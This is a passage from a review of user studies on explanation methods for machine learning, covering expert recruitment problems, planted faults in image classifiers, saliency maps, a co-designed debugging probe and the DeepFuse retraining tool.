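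One questionnaire result even suggests that many did not. At least half of the participants strongly agreed that the explanations showed how accurate the model was, although none of the three methods is designed to show this. Permutation importance comes closest, but it measures a loss of performance, not the original level. Participants may have interpreted the statement loosely, or they may have filled a gap in the explanations with an assumption, as Xuan and colleagues observed in their interviews.

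Experts' harsher ratings fit the scepticism that Naqvi and colleagues observed. But Abarca and colleagues did not test whether the critical participants understood the model better, and the experts who doubted SHAP scored no higher than the novices who trusted it. When an expert complains that an explanation lacks detail, toolmakers should therefore check whether adding that detail improves anyone's answers.

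### Who counts as an expert

All of these comparisons depend on participants having the background they claim. Naqvi and colleagues first advertised on machine learning forums on Reddit and on LinkedIn, and received 400 responses with high scores on a 31-question multiple-choice test of AI knowledge. Interviews showed that most of these people knew far less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. They do not report how many of the 400 they interviewed. The team had also asked people to rate their own AI skills, but nearly everyone gave themselves high ratings, so the ratings did not help distinguish experts from novices.

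The researchers discarded that round and recruited again through university newsletters, professional groups and trusted contacts. They received 290 responses, of which 108 qualified and 23 led to a completed session. Participants had to keep their cameras on and describe their most recent project.

Self-ratings are poor proof of expertise, as are unsupervised online tests that a chatbot can answer. Kaur and colleagues relied on self-ratings alone in their 2024 experiment. They recruited through Reddit, Twitter, Discord, Slack and mailing lists, and accepted adults who rated their machine learning experience at 2 or more on a scale from 0 to 7. People could have exaggerated their experience to get a gift card. Chatbots probably had little effect on the results, because the survey described 2022 as the present and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November.

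Impostors would explain why the tool groups scored close to guessing. They would explain the control group's 59.2% only if they dropped out of that group more often than out of the others. That is quite possible, since someone who can't program could click through a page of charts in four minutes but might well give up on a notebook with no ready-made explanations. The missing drop-out figures therefore matter more given what Naqvi and colleagues found. The best way to settle the question would be to repeat the experiment with participants whose skills the researchers had checked.

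Studies inside companies, such as Gamut at Microsoft and Baghele's at ING, largely avoid the problem of verifying expertise because the employer has already checked people's skills. However, their participants may be more alike than practitioners at large, as may people recruited through trusted contacts. Abarca and colleagues do not say how they decided who was an expert.

The second round of recruitment solved the problem of impostors, but deciding who was an expert remained difficult. Naqvi and colleagues separated experts from novices at a score of 67% on the knowledge test, and reclassified people when the interview gave a different impression. They describe such cases as rare, but in their list of participants, seven of the eleven novices scored above 67% and one of the twelve experts scored 45%. One novice had the joint highest score, 93.55%, and 40 months of work experience, while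 two experts had five months. On average, the experts had worked for 23 months and the novices for 14.5.

The experts were between 23 and 30 years old, and none had worked for more than five and a half years. The study therefore compares people at the start of their careers with others slightly further along. Practitioners with fifteen years of experience might behave differently from both groups.

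The way the team sorted participants may also have shaped its main finding, that experts begin with purposes and hypotheses. The team decided who was an expert from interviews in which participants described how they usually work and make decisions. If talking about purposes and hypotheses made someone more likely to count as an expert, that would help explain the finding. The team set the two labels aside during the first stage of analysing the transcripts, which made analysts less likely to see what they expected, but the sorting had already been done. A cleaner design would sort people by something other than how they describe their work, such as models they have put into use, and then observe how they approach a new model.

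## Planted defects in image classifiers: whether the explanation shows the fault at all

An expert can miss a model's fault because they misread the explanation or because the explanation contains no sign of the fault. Teaching or a clearer display may correct a misreading, but neither helps if the evidence is missing. In the census study, the false age of 38 produced a visible spike, so the evidence was there even though some data scientists overlooked it. It is less certain that saliency maps of image classifiers contain evidence of a fault.

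Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) examined the two possibilities separately in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They planted faults in image classifiers, measured by computer whether the faults showed in the maps, and then asked people to judge the models.

The researchers sort faults by where they enter the process of training and using a model. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimize the loss L on images X with labels Y, and the trained model f then labels a new image x. In the table, a prime marks the part the researchers corrupted.

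| Where the fault enters | What the researchers did | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Gave each kind of animal its own background | minimise L(X′, Y; θ) |
| Training data | Swapped the labels of 10% of the images | minimise L(X, Y′; θ) |
| Model | Replaced trained weights with random ones | f(x; θ′) |
| Time of use | Gave the model a kind of image it had never seen | f(x′; θ) |

### From training data to saliency map

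The planted background is the easiest fault to follow. The researchers took about 10,000 pictures, half of dogs and half of birds, and placed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures can reduce its loss just as well by recognising the sky as by recognising a bird. To check whether the network had learned the backgrounds, the researchers showed it backgrounds with no animals, and it gave the matching label 97% of the time.

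They then computed saliency maps. The simplest method, called Gradient, gives pixel i the score

|∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ|

where F is the model's output. The score is high if a slight change to the pixel would change the output a lot. For a model that relies on the sky, the sky should light up and the bird should stay dark.

The researchers tested 15 attribution methods by comparing each method's map with an ideal one that puts all the weight on the background. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08.

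A more lenient comparison weighted the ideal map by each method's own map of the empty background, and all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. One of the two variants that had failed the first comparison scored highest. A high lenient score therefore shows that the map of the background changes little when an animal appears, not that a person would find the map suspicious. Still, most of the maps did contain evidence of this fault.

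The explanations often did not reveal the other faults. The researchers compared maps of the same training picture from two models, one trained with the right label for it and one with the wrong label. The maps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, so a tester who saw only one would have little evidence that the label was wrong. When the researchers replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random ones, Guided Backprop and several related methods produced almost the same maps as before.

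In the last test, a model trained on handwritten digits was given pictures of clothes. Its Gradient maps had a visual similarity of 0.70 to those of a model trained on clothes, although the two models' pixel rankings were unrelated (correlation 0.001). In comments on NeurIPS's page for *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), a reviewer asked how to interpret such a combination. The visual similarity probably matters more for a human tester, because people look at the picture and don't rank its pixels.

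### Would you sell this model?

The researchers recruited 54 people for the user study through a university mailing list. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. Participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predicted breed and a saliency map for each. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and chose one of four prepared reasons or wrote their own.

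The models distinguished ten dog breeds. In the version with planted backgrounds, each breed had its own scene, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. Participants saw this model's output on pictures with the same scenes, so its predictions were presumably mostly right and the maps were the main sign of the fault.

With Gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating fell from 4 for the sound model to 2 for this faulty one. With Integrated Gradients, the median rating was 3 for both models, and the mean was slightly higher for the faulty model (3.05) than for the sound one (2.81). Most participants said the faulty model's map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. They had read the map correctly, but some of them still recommended the model. So besides misreading the evidence or not having it, a tester can see it and not act on it. Many respondents in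 the census survey seem to have done the same with scrambled charts.

Participants firmly rejected the models with the other faults, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. For this part of the study the researchers had randomised all the training labels instead of 10%, so the errors would have been hard to miss. The same reviewer objected that participants could give only one reason. Someone who noticed both a wrong label and an odd map would probably name the label, which is more obvious. The reviewer suggested showing only correct predictions. The study also had no group without maps, so it can't show how much the maps helped.

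### A signal that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the tester, unlike the researchers in the 2020 study, doesn't know where to look. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

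They used X-rays of hands, which the model sorts into five stages of growth, as well as X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In one class of training images they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a model had learned the signal, they took images that it did not assign to this class, added the signal, and counted how many changed to the class:

spurious score = P( f(x with signal) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

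Here j is the class that carried the signal in training. If the model places 500 hand X-rays outside the pre-puberty class, and adding the tag moves 450 of them into it, the score is 0.90. The researchers called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85, and sound if it scored below 0.10 for every signal and class.

They then compared explanations in four ways. E(f, x) is the explanation of model f for image x, S is the similarity between two explanations, and "truth" is a map that marks only the signal.

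- Known signal: S( E(faulty, x with signal), truth ). A high value means that the map reveals the signal when the image contains it.
- Cause for concern: S( E(faulty, x), E(sound, x) ). A high value means that the faulty model's maps of ordinary images look normal.
- False alarm: S( E(sound, x with signal), E(faulty, x with signal) ). A high value means that a sound model may look faulty.
- False alarm against the truth: S( E(sound, x with signal), truth ). A high value means that the map marks the signal even though the model ignores it.

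The similarities for the hand X-rays are below. The first and third columns of numbers give the range for Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

| Measure | Tag, three methods | Tag, Guided Backprop | Blur, three methods | Blur, Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |
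| False alarm against the truth | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 | – | – |

If an image contains the tag, the maps point to it fairly well. Guided Backprop seems best at this, but when the model ignores the tag, it also marks the tag more strongly than the other methods do. This fits the earlier finding that its maps hardly depend on a network's upper layers.

The maps did not reveal the blur even in blurred images. But an appendix table gives much higher values for blur (0.49 to 0.92) on what looks like the same measure, which the table does not define, so this result is less certain than the one for the tag.

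Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern measure that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. The figures support this only for Guided Backprop. By the paper's rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so the other methods produced noticeably different maps for faulty and sound models. The conclusion is still plausible, because a tester has no sound version of the model to compare with, and an odd map of a hand without a tag wouldn't show that tags are the problem. But interpreting a similarity of 0.37 would also require knowing how similar the maps of two separately trained sound models are.

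### Why suspicion matters

A signal can be unknown because the tester has not thought of it or because none of the available images contains it. The cause-for-concern measure covers only images without the signal. To find the tag with a saliency map, the tester has to look at an image that contains the tag and ask for an explanation of the class the tag stands for.

Someone who suspects hospital tags can pick out such images at once. Someone who doesn't has to come across one. If a share p of the images carry the tag and the tester inspects m maps at random, the chance of seeing at least one tagged image is

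1 − (1 − p)^m

A tester who looks at 20 maps has a 64% chance of seeing at least one tagged image if one image in twenty has a tag, but only an 18% chance if one in a hundred does. The tester still has to recognise the highlighted tag as a fault, and the false-alarm figures show that a highlighted tag does not prove that the model uses it.

To test the effect of warning people about possible spurious signals, the researchers ran a second study in which 200 people rated dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. They gave the warning only to a randomly chosen group. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores, influential training images, or only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

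| What participants saw | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group given both a warning and concept scores leaned towards rejecting the faulty model. A warning did not help people who saw only the predictions. The researchers call the methods ineffective because, without a warning, no group's median rating fell below the midpoint, which is a strict standard. SmoothGrad maps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4, so they raised some doubt about the faulty model in particular. The training images lowered both ratings, which looks more like general caution.

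The paper describes the participants as practitioners, but only 30 were machine learning researchers and 21 were practitioners. Another 50 reported major familiarity with the subject, and 99 reported little or none. The medians combine all these groups, so they can't show whether experienced model builders would have done better.

### Other kinds of explanation

The concept scores came from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, which the user defines by collecting example images, such as X-rays with hospital tags. The method finds the direction in one of the network's inner layers that separates these images from others, and calculates how much the class's output changes in that direction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but it missed the blur. When the researchers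 tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between the faulty and the sound model.

Other methods rank training images by an estimate of how much each one affected the model's error on a single test image. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues found that such a ranking could help find wrong labels, where saliency maps had failed. A tester using the ranking had to check 11% of the training set on average to find a mislabelled image, compared with about half when searching in random order. To detect a spurious tag, however, the tester must choose a tagged test image and then notice that the top-ranked training images have tags too.

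Looking at groups of images may make an unsuspected signal easier to find. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes SpRAy, which clusters the saliency maps of many images, so predictions based on a tag may form their own cluster. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) groups images whose predictions depend on similar training examples, and uses these examples to explain each group. A tester can then inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps, without specifying the signal first.

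Grouping still requires images that contain the signal, but the *Reproducibility study* points out that the tester's own test data often include some. The study adds that audits with explanation methods have repeatedly found non-obvious faults in accurate models. Such successes are more likely to be published than failed searches, but they show that the 2022 result does not hold in every case.

Another option is to generate the missing images. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in a network, such as a smiley that made it label almost any picture a bullfrog. Even in images that contained a trigger, most of the 16 attribution methods they tested struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector did. Nine other methods synthesised images that provoke the wrong label, so users didn't need an example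 of the trigger. The researchers showed the results to 1,000 survey participants, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. With no single method did participants pick correctly more than half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Their task was also easier than a real tester's, because the list included the right answer.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from tests with doctored datasets and deliberately faulty models might not carry over to real debugging. Casper and colleagues note that real faults may be harder to find than planted triggers, which networks learn especially strongly. Adebayo and colleagues kept only faulty models that followed the planted signal at least 85% of the time, whereas a real model may use such a signal alongside proper evidence. *Concept-Based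 Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) examined three widely used kinds of image model and found that many of their decisions rested on such a mixture.

The tests could also be too hard, because the study participants had only what was on the screen. A tester at work can ask where the images came from, and may know that one hospital tags its X-rays.

Newer experiments vary the strength and form of the fault. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) put a coloured patch on none to all of the dog pictures in a training set, in 17 steps, and tested whether the model then mistook patched ships for dogs. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) planted a patch, a telltale background or a colour cast over the whole image. The colour cast poses much the same problem as the blur, since it has no specific location for a map to highlight.

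The most direct attempt to find unsuspected signals replaces the human tester with an AI agent. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that guesses which features a model relies on, generates or edits pictures to test the guess, and revises it if the model's scores don't fit. On 130 models with planted dependencies, it predicted the models' behaviour better than agents that did not check their own conclusions. In two widely used models, it found dependencies that the researchers say nobody had reported, such as one model's reliance on classrooms to recognise teachers.

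The agent can make the images that a human tester lacks, but it still has to test the right feature. It did worse on dependencies that run against common associations, and Li and colleagues suspect that its language model favoured the expected ones. When either of two features was enough to trigger a model, the agent found both in only 20% of cases, probably because it stopped after the first. This resembles the satisficing seen in people. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long surpassed, so a current agent might do better. The planted faults were also artificial in a new way, because the researchers combined two existing models by a rule instead of training one model to learn the dependency from data.

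Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) did something similar for sound in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers*. Their system extracts the passages that explain a classifier's decisions, has AI models describe them, and lists the ideas that recur. It revealed, for example, that a model recognised applause by the laughter that came with it. Nobody had to suspect laughter beforehand, but a person still has to read the list and decide that laughter is the wrong reason.

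These systems weaken the claim that explanations can't reveal an unsuspected signal, but they don't overturn the result for people who inspect saliency maps one at a time, because Li and colleagues scored their agent using generated images and a language model as judge. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) did ask people to mark spurious concepts in image classifiers. But its instructions explained the problem with the example of wolves and snow, and the researchers had added some likely spurious concepts to the list for one of the models. Its participants had therefore been alerted to the problem, like the group that received a warning in 2022. A fairer test would give practitioners the newer tools' reports without hints, and include some sound models to count false alarms.

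## Finding and correcting faults in image classifiers: a co-created probe and DeepFuse

A practitioner who sees an odd saliency map still has to work out what caused it and how to fix the model. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, studied the search for causes using a design probe that practitioners helped shape. They borrowed the terms "failure" and "bug" from software engineering. A failure is a visible difference between what a model does and what it should do, such as a wrong label, and a bug is its cause, such as a gap in the training images.

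The steps of debugging also come from software engineering. An engineer gathers context, forms a hypothesis about the bug, finds a way to test it, runs the test, and either revises the hypothesis or applies a fix. Debugging is reactive when it starts from a visible failure, and proactive when the engineer looks for faults even though nothing seems wrong.

### Designing the probe with practitioners

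Eighteen practitioners took part in the formative study and the co-creation sessions, in which researchers and future users design a tool together. The researchers described an imaginary scene classifier and showed participants pictures with their true and predicted labels, including some correct predictions that relied on irrelevant features. Participants explained how they would decide whether the model was ready for release and identify its failures. In the co-creation sessions, they also saw mock-up screens and said what was missing, irrelevant or unclear. The researchers revised the screens after each interview, moving from rough sketches to nearly finished designs.

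Several comments changed the design. Participants found numerical scores hard to use, so the team turned them into bar charts. A few wanted the main functions on one screen, so the team added a dashboard. Others wanted to know how often a visual feature mattered across many images and suggested paying online workers to label them. The probe's global explanations work roughly this way. Some participants wanted to understand the subject before they looked at the model, while others never explicitly consulted expert knowledge. The probe therefore puts expert information on a separate page that users can open or ignore.

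A few participants wanted to remove an object from a picture and see whether the prediction changed. This proved too difficult, so the probe instead lets users search for existing pictures with or without that object. Comparing these pictures gives weaker evidence, because pictures with a cactus, for example, may also differ from those without one in their light, background or camera angle.

The finished probe has nine functions, illustrated here with the model that the researchers later used to test it, which identifies birds.

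| Function | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Performance | Which species does the model confuse? |
| Data exploration | How varied are the pictures of each species? |
| Local explanations | Which pixels led to this label? |
| Global explanations | What does the model generally use to recognise a gila woodpecker? |
| Comparison | Why did two pictures of one species get different labels? |
| Ranking | Which features most often go with wrong labels? |
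| "What if" questions | What would the model predict without the cactus? |
| Search | Does the model use the colour of the wings at all? |
| Expert knowledge | What would an ornithologist look for? |

The local explanations are SmoothGrad saliency maps, with a list of words for what each map highlights. The global explanations come from a method called SECA. Online workers describe the highlighted parts of many pictures in words such as "cactus" or "red crown", and software finds the features, or combinations of features, that go with each predicted species. Two of the scores for a feature c are

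frequency = (pictures whose map highlights c) / (all pictures)

correctness = (correctly labelled pictures whose map highlights c) / (pictures whose map highlights c)

If the maps highlight a cactus in 20 of 100 pictures and the model labels 5 of those 20 correctly, the cactus scores 20% and 25%. Another score measures how strongly a feature is associated with particular species. A cactus that appears only in the maps of gila woodpeckers scores high, while a wing that appears for every species scores low. All these scores depend on the workers' words and on saliency maps, which don't show what property of a region mattered.

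### From a wrong label to a cause

The main study consisted of another 18 one-hour sessions. Participants took over a bird classifier from an intern who had left the company. They had to decide whether it was ready for release and, if not, what to improve. The researchers had planted bugs in the classifier through their choice of training pictures.

| Species | What the training pictures had in common | Consequence |
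|---|---|---|
| Pine grosbeak | Red birds, which are the males | The model fails on females, which are yellow |
| Monk parakeet | The only green birds in the set | Green alone is enough for the model |
| Gila woodpecker | A cactus | The model fails when there is no cactus |
| Hooded merganser | Water | The labels are right, but for the wrong reason |

Participants could also notice that the intern had collected pictures from the web, which may differ from the photographs that users would take.

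In one example, participants combined the functions to investigate a wrong label. They started from the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the model gives each label to pictures of each species, and found a single American goldfinch labelled as a pine grosbeak. The model had scored this picture 0.92 for pine grosbeak and 0.03 for goldfinch. Clicking on that cell in the matrix opened the picture beside correctly labelled birds of both species, each with its saliency map. The global explanations showed that the model generally recognised grosbeaks by the colour red. Participants found a reddish area in the goldfinch picture, caused by the photograph's brightness, and concluded that it had misled the model.

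Neither kind of explanation would have been enough alone. The global list has no entry for brightness, and a single map can't show how much the model relies on red in general. Even with both, the conclusion is still a well-supported guess. Confirming it would require correcting the picture's colour and running the model again, which the probe did not allow.

Participants also found the opposite error, in which the model mistook yellow female grosbeaks for goldfinches. They could trace this error to the training data, and five people suggested adding classes, for example by separating male and female grosbeaks. Three others thought the data processing was at fault, because the pictures were too low in resolution or the birds in them too small for the model to tell similar species apart.

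### What eighteen people found and missed

Six participants had built at most one computer vision model, five had been building them for less than four years, and seven for longer. The researchers gave one point for a bug with a suitable correction and half a point for a well-described bug without one. On average, participants found 3.5 bugs with corrections, and the best found seven. Balayn and colleagues say that two thirds of participants searched successfully, but do not say how many bugs count as success.

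The average is probably higher than what people would find unaided, because the researchers discussed four specific failures with participants after they explored freely. Participants rarely considered that a correct label might rest on a bad feature until someone prompted them. The charts also leave out three experienced participants who found fewer than two bugs each. The paper does not make clear whether the average leaves them out too. If it does, the average for all 18 would be about 3.2 at most.

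Different explanations helped at different steps. To form a hypothesis, most participants picked a cell of the confusion matrix and compared the saliency maps of two species. The global list was quicker for common faults, and five participants combined it with their background knowledge to question features such as cactus and water. For rare failures, participants had to study individual pictures. To check a hypothesis, they often switched from one kind of explanation to the other. For example, someone who suspected the cactus after seeing a saliency map would look for it in the global list. Half of the participants used the search function, mainly for such checks.

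All but one participant preferred visual explanations to text, but the text helped people who knew little about birds and could not name the highlighted part. All but one also used the expert information, though not for every failure. Two participants realised that the model was missing the difference in body colour between two woodpeckers, but they did not read about grosbeaks and goldfinches, so they did not find the bug involving the females.

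Experienced participants generally found more bugs but mostly stayed with saliency maps, while those with less experience tried more kinds of explanation. Hohman and colleagues saw the opposite with Gamut, where the most experienced data scientists combined local and global views. Balayn and colleagues suggest that computer vision experts simply had no practice with textual global explanations.

Some beginners found little because they didn't know where to start. They did better after the researchers described how other people had used the explanations, so a few hints in the tool might be enough. Some participants wrongly assumed that whatever the map highlighted in a correctly labelled picture must be a proper feature, and that any different feature in a mislabelled picture must be the fault. The model could, for example, label the gila woodpecker correctly from the cactus. Others settled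 on a cause after a few pictures. One person decided that the model relied too much on colour for most species and found pictures that fit this explanation, but didn't work out which colours and species were affected or look for other bugs.

Few participants questioned the explanations. Two asked how the software computed the saliency maps, and four doubted whether the global explanations were faithful to the model. Nobody mentioned that the highlighted pixels might be partly noise, although Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps can fail to show a defect at all.

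The study had no group without the probe, so it can't show how many bugs people would have found from the pictures and the confusion matrix alone. Balayn and colleagues point out that people in the formative study proposed vaguer corrections and mostly skipped checking their hypotheses. But those people were describing what they would do with an imaginary model, whereas users of the probe could check an idea with a few clicks.

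### Whether the bird task resembles the work

In *Faulty or Ready?*, published a year later, the group (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023) studied how practitioners handle failures before they release a model. They interviewed 18 people who had worked for at least three years in companies or public organisations. The interviewees described how they would examine a model, again left behind by an intern, that recognises rooms for blind people.

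Much of what they said matches the bird sessions. Many would begin with the confusion matrix and compare correctly and wrongly labelled pictures. Saliency maps were almost the only explanations they mentioned using. Proactive debugging was rare here too, since three quarters of those with moderate or high experience discussed it only when the interviewers prompted them. The bird task therefore seems to reflect a common way of working, including its neglect of proactive debugging.

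The main difference is that the most experienced interviewees would start by trying other model architectures, training settings and ways of processing the data. One of them said, "Looking at the images is the last step." Users of the probe could not retrain anything, and the planted bugs were all in the data. The three experienced people who found fewer than two bugs did not want to look for bugs by examining features. They may have found so few because the probe did not support a sensible routine, rather than because they lacked skill.

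Practitioners also tend to test a suspected cause by changing the data or the model to fix it, retraining, and checking whether the scores improve. Only three interviewees described a more direct test, such as masking part of a picture to see whether the prediction changes. Retraining takes longer, and a better score doesn't prove that the suspected cause was right. For example, new pictures of female grosbeaks might help because they show yellow birds, or because they show grosbeaks in more varied settings.

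Interviewees had no common standard for when a model is good enough. Some left the decision to the client or to experts in the subject. One stopped looking at saliency maps once a model reached 99.9% accuracy. With the bird classifier, this practitioner would miss that the model relies on water to recognize the hooded merganser if the test pictures also showed water.

The comparison is limited because the interviewees were also discussing an invented model, and nobody watched them at work. The scenario and the number of interviews match those of the probe's formative study, so the two papers may draw on some of the same interviews. One interviewee called the scenario very realistic, but watching a team debug its own model would be a stronger check.

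### Marking where a model should look

A practitioner who finds a bad feature with the probe still has to correct the model by other means. In *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) built DeepFuse, which lets users do both with convolutional neural networks, a common type of image model. Users look at saliency maps made with Grad-CAM, which highlight what engineers often call the model's "attention". They then mark the region the model should have used and retrain the model with these marks.

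The researchers first interviewed five practitioners with three to eight years' experience in machine learning. One wanted to see the map for every picture but usually managed to check only those for wrong predictions, or fewer. Another worked on a model with more than 4,000 classes and could consider only a few major ones. A third felt that picking out good and bad maps was cherry-picking, because nobody could tell whether a few odd maps revealed a pattern or were noise.

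Even when practitioners found unreasonable maps, they often could not act on them. One imagined a drawing program in which he could guide the model to the features it had missed and then retrain it. But the practitioners would not put much extra work into such a tool, and they did not want to lose accuracy, which one called "still the king".

To reduce the work, DeepFuse uses an object detector that recognises 80 kinds of object. The detector lists the objects in the highlighted part of each picture, and the user selects the kinds that are relevant to the task. DeepFuse then sorts the attention maps into reasonable and unreasonable, and the user can correct the sorting with a click. For each unreasonable map, the tool proposes an outline around the relevant object, which the user can accept or redraw. After retraining, a table divides the predictions into four groups by whether the label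 was right and whether the attention was reasonable. A right label with unreasonable attention counts as a lucky guess.

Ordinary retraining minimises the prediction loss, a measure of how wrong the labels are. DeepFuse adds an attention loss, which measures how far the saliency map departs from the user's marks. In simplified form,

total loss = prediction loss + λ × attention loss

where λ determines how much the marks count. Suppose a photograph of a man has a green star in the corner. Divide it into four regions and let the user mark the face and body with 1 and everything else with 0. Take the average difference between map and marks as the attention loss, and −ln(p) as the prediction loss, where p is the probability the model gives to the right label. (DeepFuse's own method, RES, is more elaborate, so that it can cope with rough or incomplete outlines.) Two candidate models might compare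 as follows:

| | Star | Face | Body | Background | Attention loss | p | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's marks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

Without the marks (λ = 0), training favors model A, which relies on the star. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.81 for A and 0.37 for B, so training favors B. If λ is below about 0.21, training still favors A. The marks therefore influence training but don't guarantee that the model will follow them, whereas an edit to a curve in GAM Changer changes the model exactly as drawn.

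### Two days with a faulty classifier

To test DeepFuse, Sun and colleagues trained a model to label photographs of people as men or women. They acknowledge that using two labels leaves out gender minorities, and say they chose the task because it is common in research on this kind of bias. They took 2,000 photographs from a public collection and added a green star to a third of the training pictures of men. In the validation and test pictures, only women had stars. The model was 74% accurate on ordinary pictures but only 43.8% accurate on the validation set, where it mislabelled 77.6% of the women.

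The abstract describes the 12 participants as experienced engineers, but in the paper's list, eight called themselves experienced, three intermediate and one a beginner. Half worked in universities and half in industry. On the first day, they spent an average of about 25 minutes examining and marking the 500 validation pictures. Retraining took hours, so they came back the next day and spent about 20 minutes reviewing the results on 500 test pictures.

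| Model | Accuracy | Overlap with the person (IoU) | Reasonable attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 0.12 | 51.8% |
| Ordinary retraining | 79.0% | 0.26 | 79.4% |
| Retraining with marks (average of 12) | 82.95% | 0.39 | 89.55% |

IoU, or intersection over union, compares the highlighted area A with the area P occupied by the person:

IoU = |A ∩ P| / |A ∪ P|

IoU can be low even when all of the attention is on the person. For example, a highlight that covers 40% of the person and nothing else has an IoU of 0.40.

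All 12 participants' models did better than the ordinarily retrained one on all three measures. But most of the improvement in accuracy came from ordinary retraining. The marks added about four percentage points, or 20 more correct pictures out of 500. Sun and colleagues report that this difference is highly significant (p < 0.00001), but they had only one ordinarily retrained model and treated it as 12 in the test. Training the same model again with a different random start usually changes its accuracy a little, so we can't tell how unusual a four-point gain is without several such runs, though it is encouraging that all 12 models were better.

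It is also unclear how much the engineers contributed, since the object detector had proposed the outlines. Retraining another model on the detector's uncorrected outlines would have shown whether the engineers' judgement made a difference.

All participants recognised the effect of the stars, but the researchers had selected people who understood the problem of misplaced attention and had begun the first session by discussing it. As with the warned testers in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, the result is weak evidence of how well engineers would spot a fault they did not suspect. The star was not one of the detector's 80 kinds of object, so it could not appear in the list of objects and participants had to notice it in the pictures.

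Participants strongly agreed that adjusting saliency maps could help in building future models, with an average rating of 6.42 out of 7. However, two rated DeepFuse less effective than their current way of improving a model. Six worried that marking was subjective and wanted consistent rules, and five doubted the tool would handle much larger datasets. One noticed that in some images, the model's attention had moved from the right place to the wrong one after retraining.

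### Whether the right place makes a better model

One of the five practitioners in the formative study argued that no test set can cover every situation, so a model that uses the right part of the picture should cope better with surprises. The results give some support for this. For most participants, retraining with marks increased the number of correct predictions with reasonable attention and reduced the number of lucky guesses. But the group of wrong predictions with reasonable attention, which marks are least likely to fix, did not change.

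For example, when the bird classifier labels a pine grosbeak by its red feathers, its attention is already on the bird. Outlining the bird would not stop the model from failing on yellow females. Marks indicate which region the model should use, but not which property of that region, so fixing this bug calls for different training pictures or classes.

The test set in the DeepFuse study makes the gain in accuracy hard to interpret. If all the women in it had stars and none of the men did, which seems likely from the reported numbers, a model could score 100% by learning that a star means a woman, the reverse of the original fault. The validation pictures, which participants marked for retraining, had the same pattern. Neither retrained model came close to 100%, so neither can have relied on this rule alone, but it may explain part of the gain. A test set with stars on equal numbers of men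 and women would have avoided this problem.

The attention scores don't remove it either, because retraining rewarded the model for matching the marks. A better match shows that the method worked as intended, but not that the model had stopped using the star. A spurious score like the one Adebayo and colleagues used, with the star as the signal, would test this more directly, but Sun and colleagues do not report one.

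*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) addresses some of the practitioners' worries about the effort of marking images. It reports that marking only a few images is enough to guide a model's attention, and that the marks can be rough. When the loss only discouraged attention outside the marked box, much larger boxes made almost no difference, but with the L1 loss, the results became markedly worse as the boxes grew. This suggests that small differences between two people's outlines matter little with a suitable loss. But these results measure where the attention falls, so they can't show that the guided models make better predictions in new situations.

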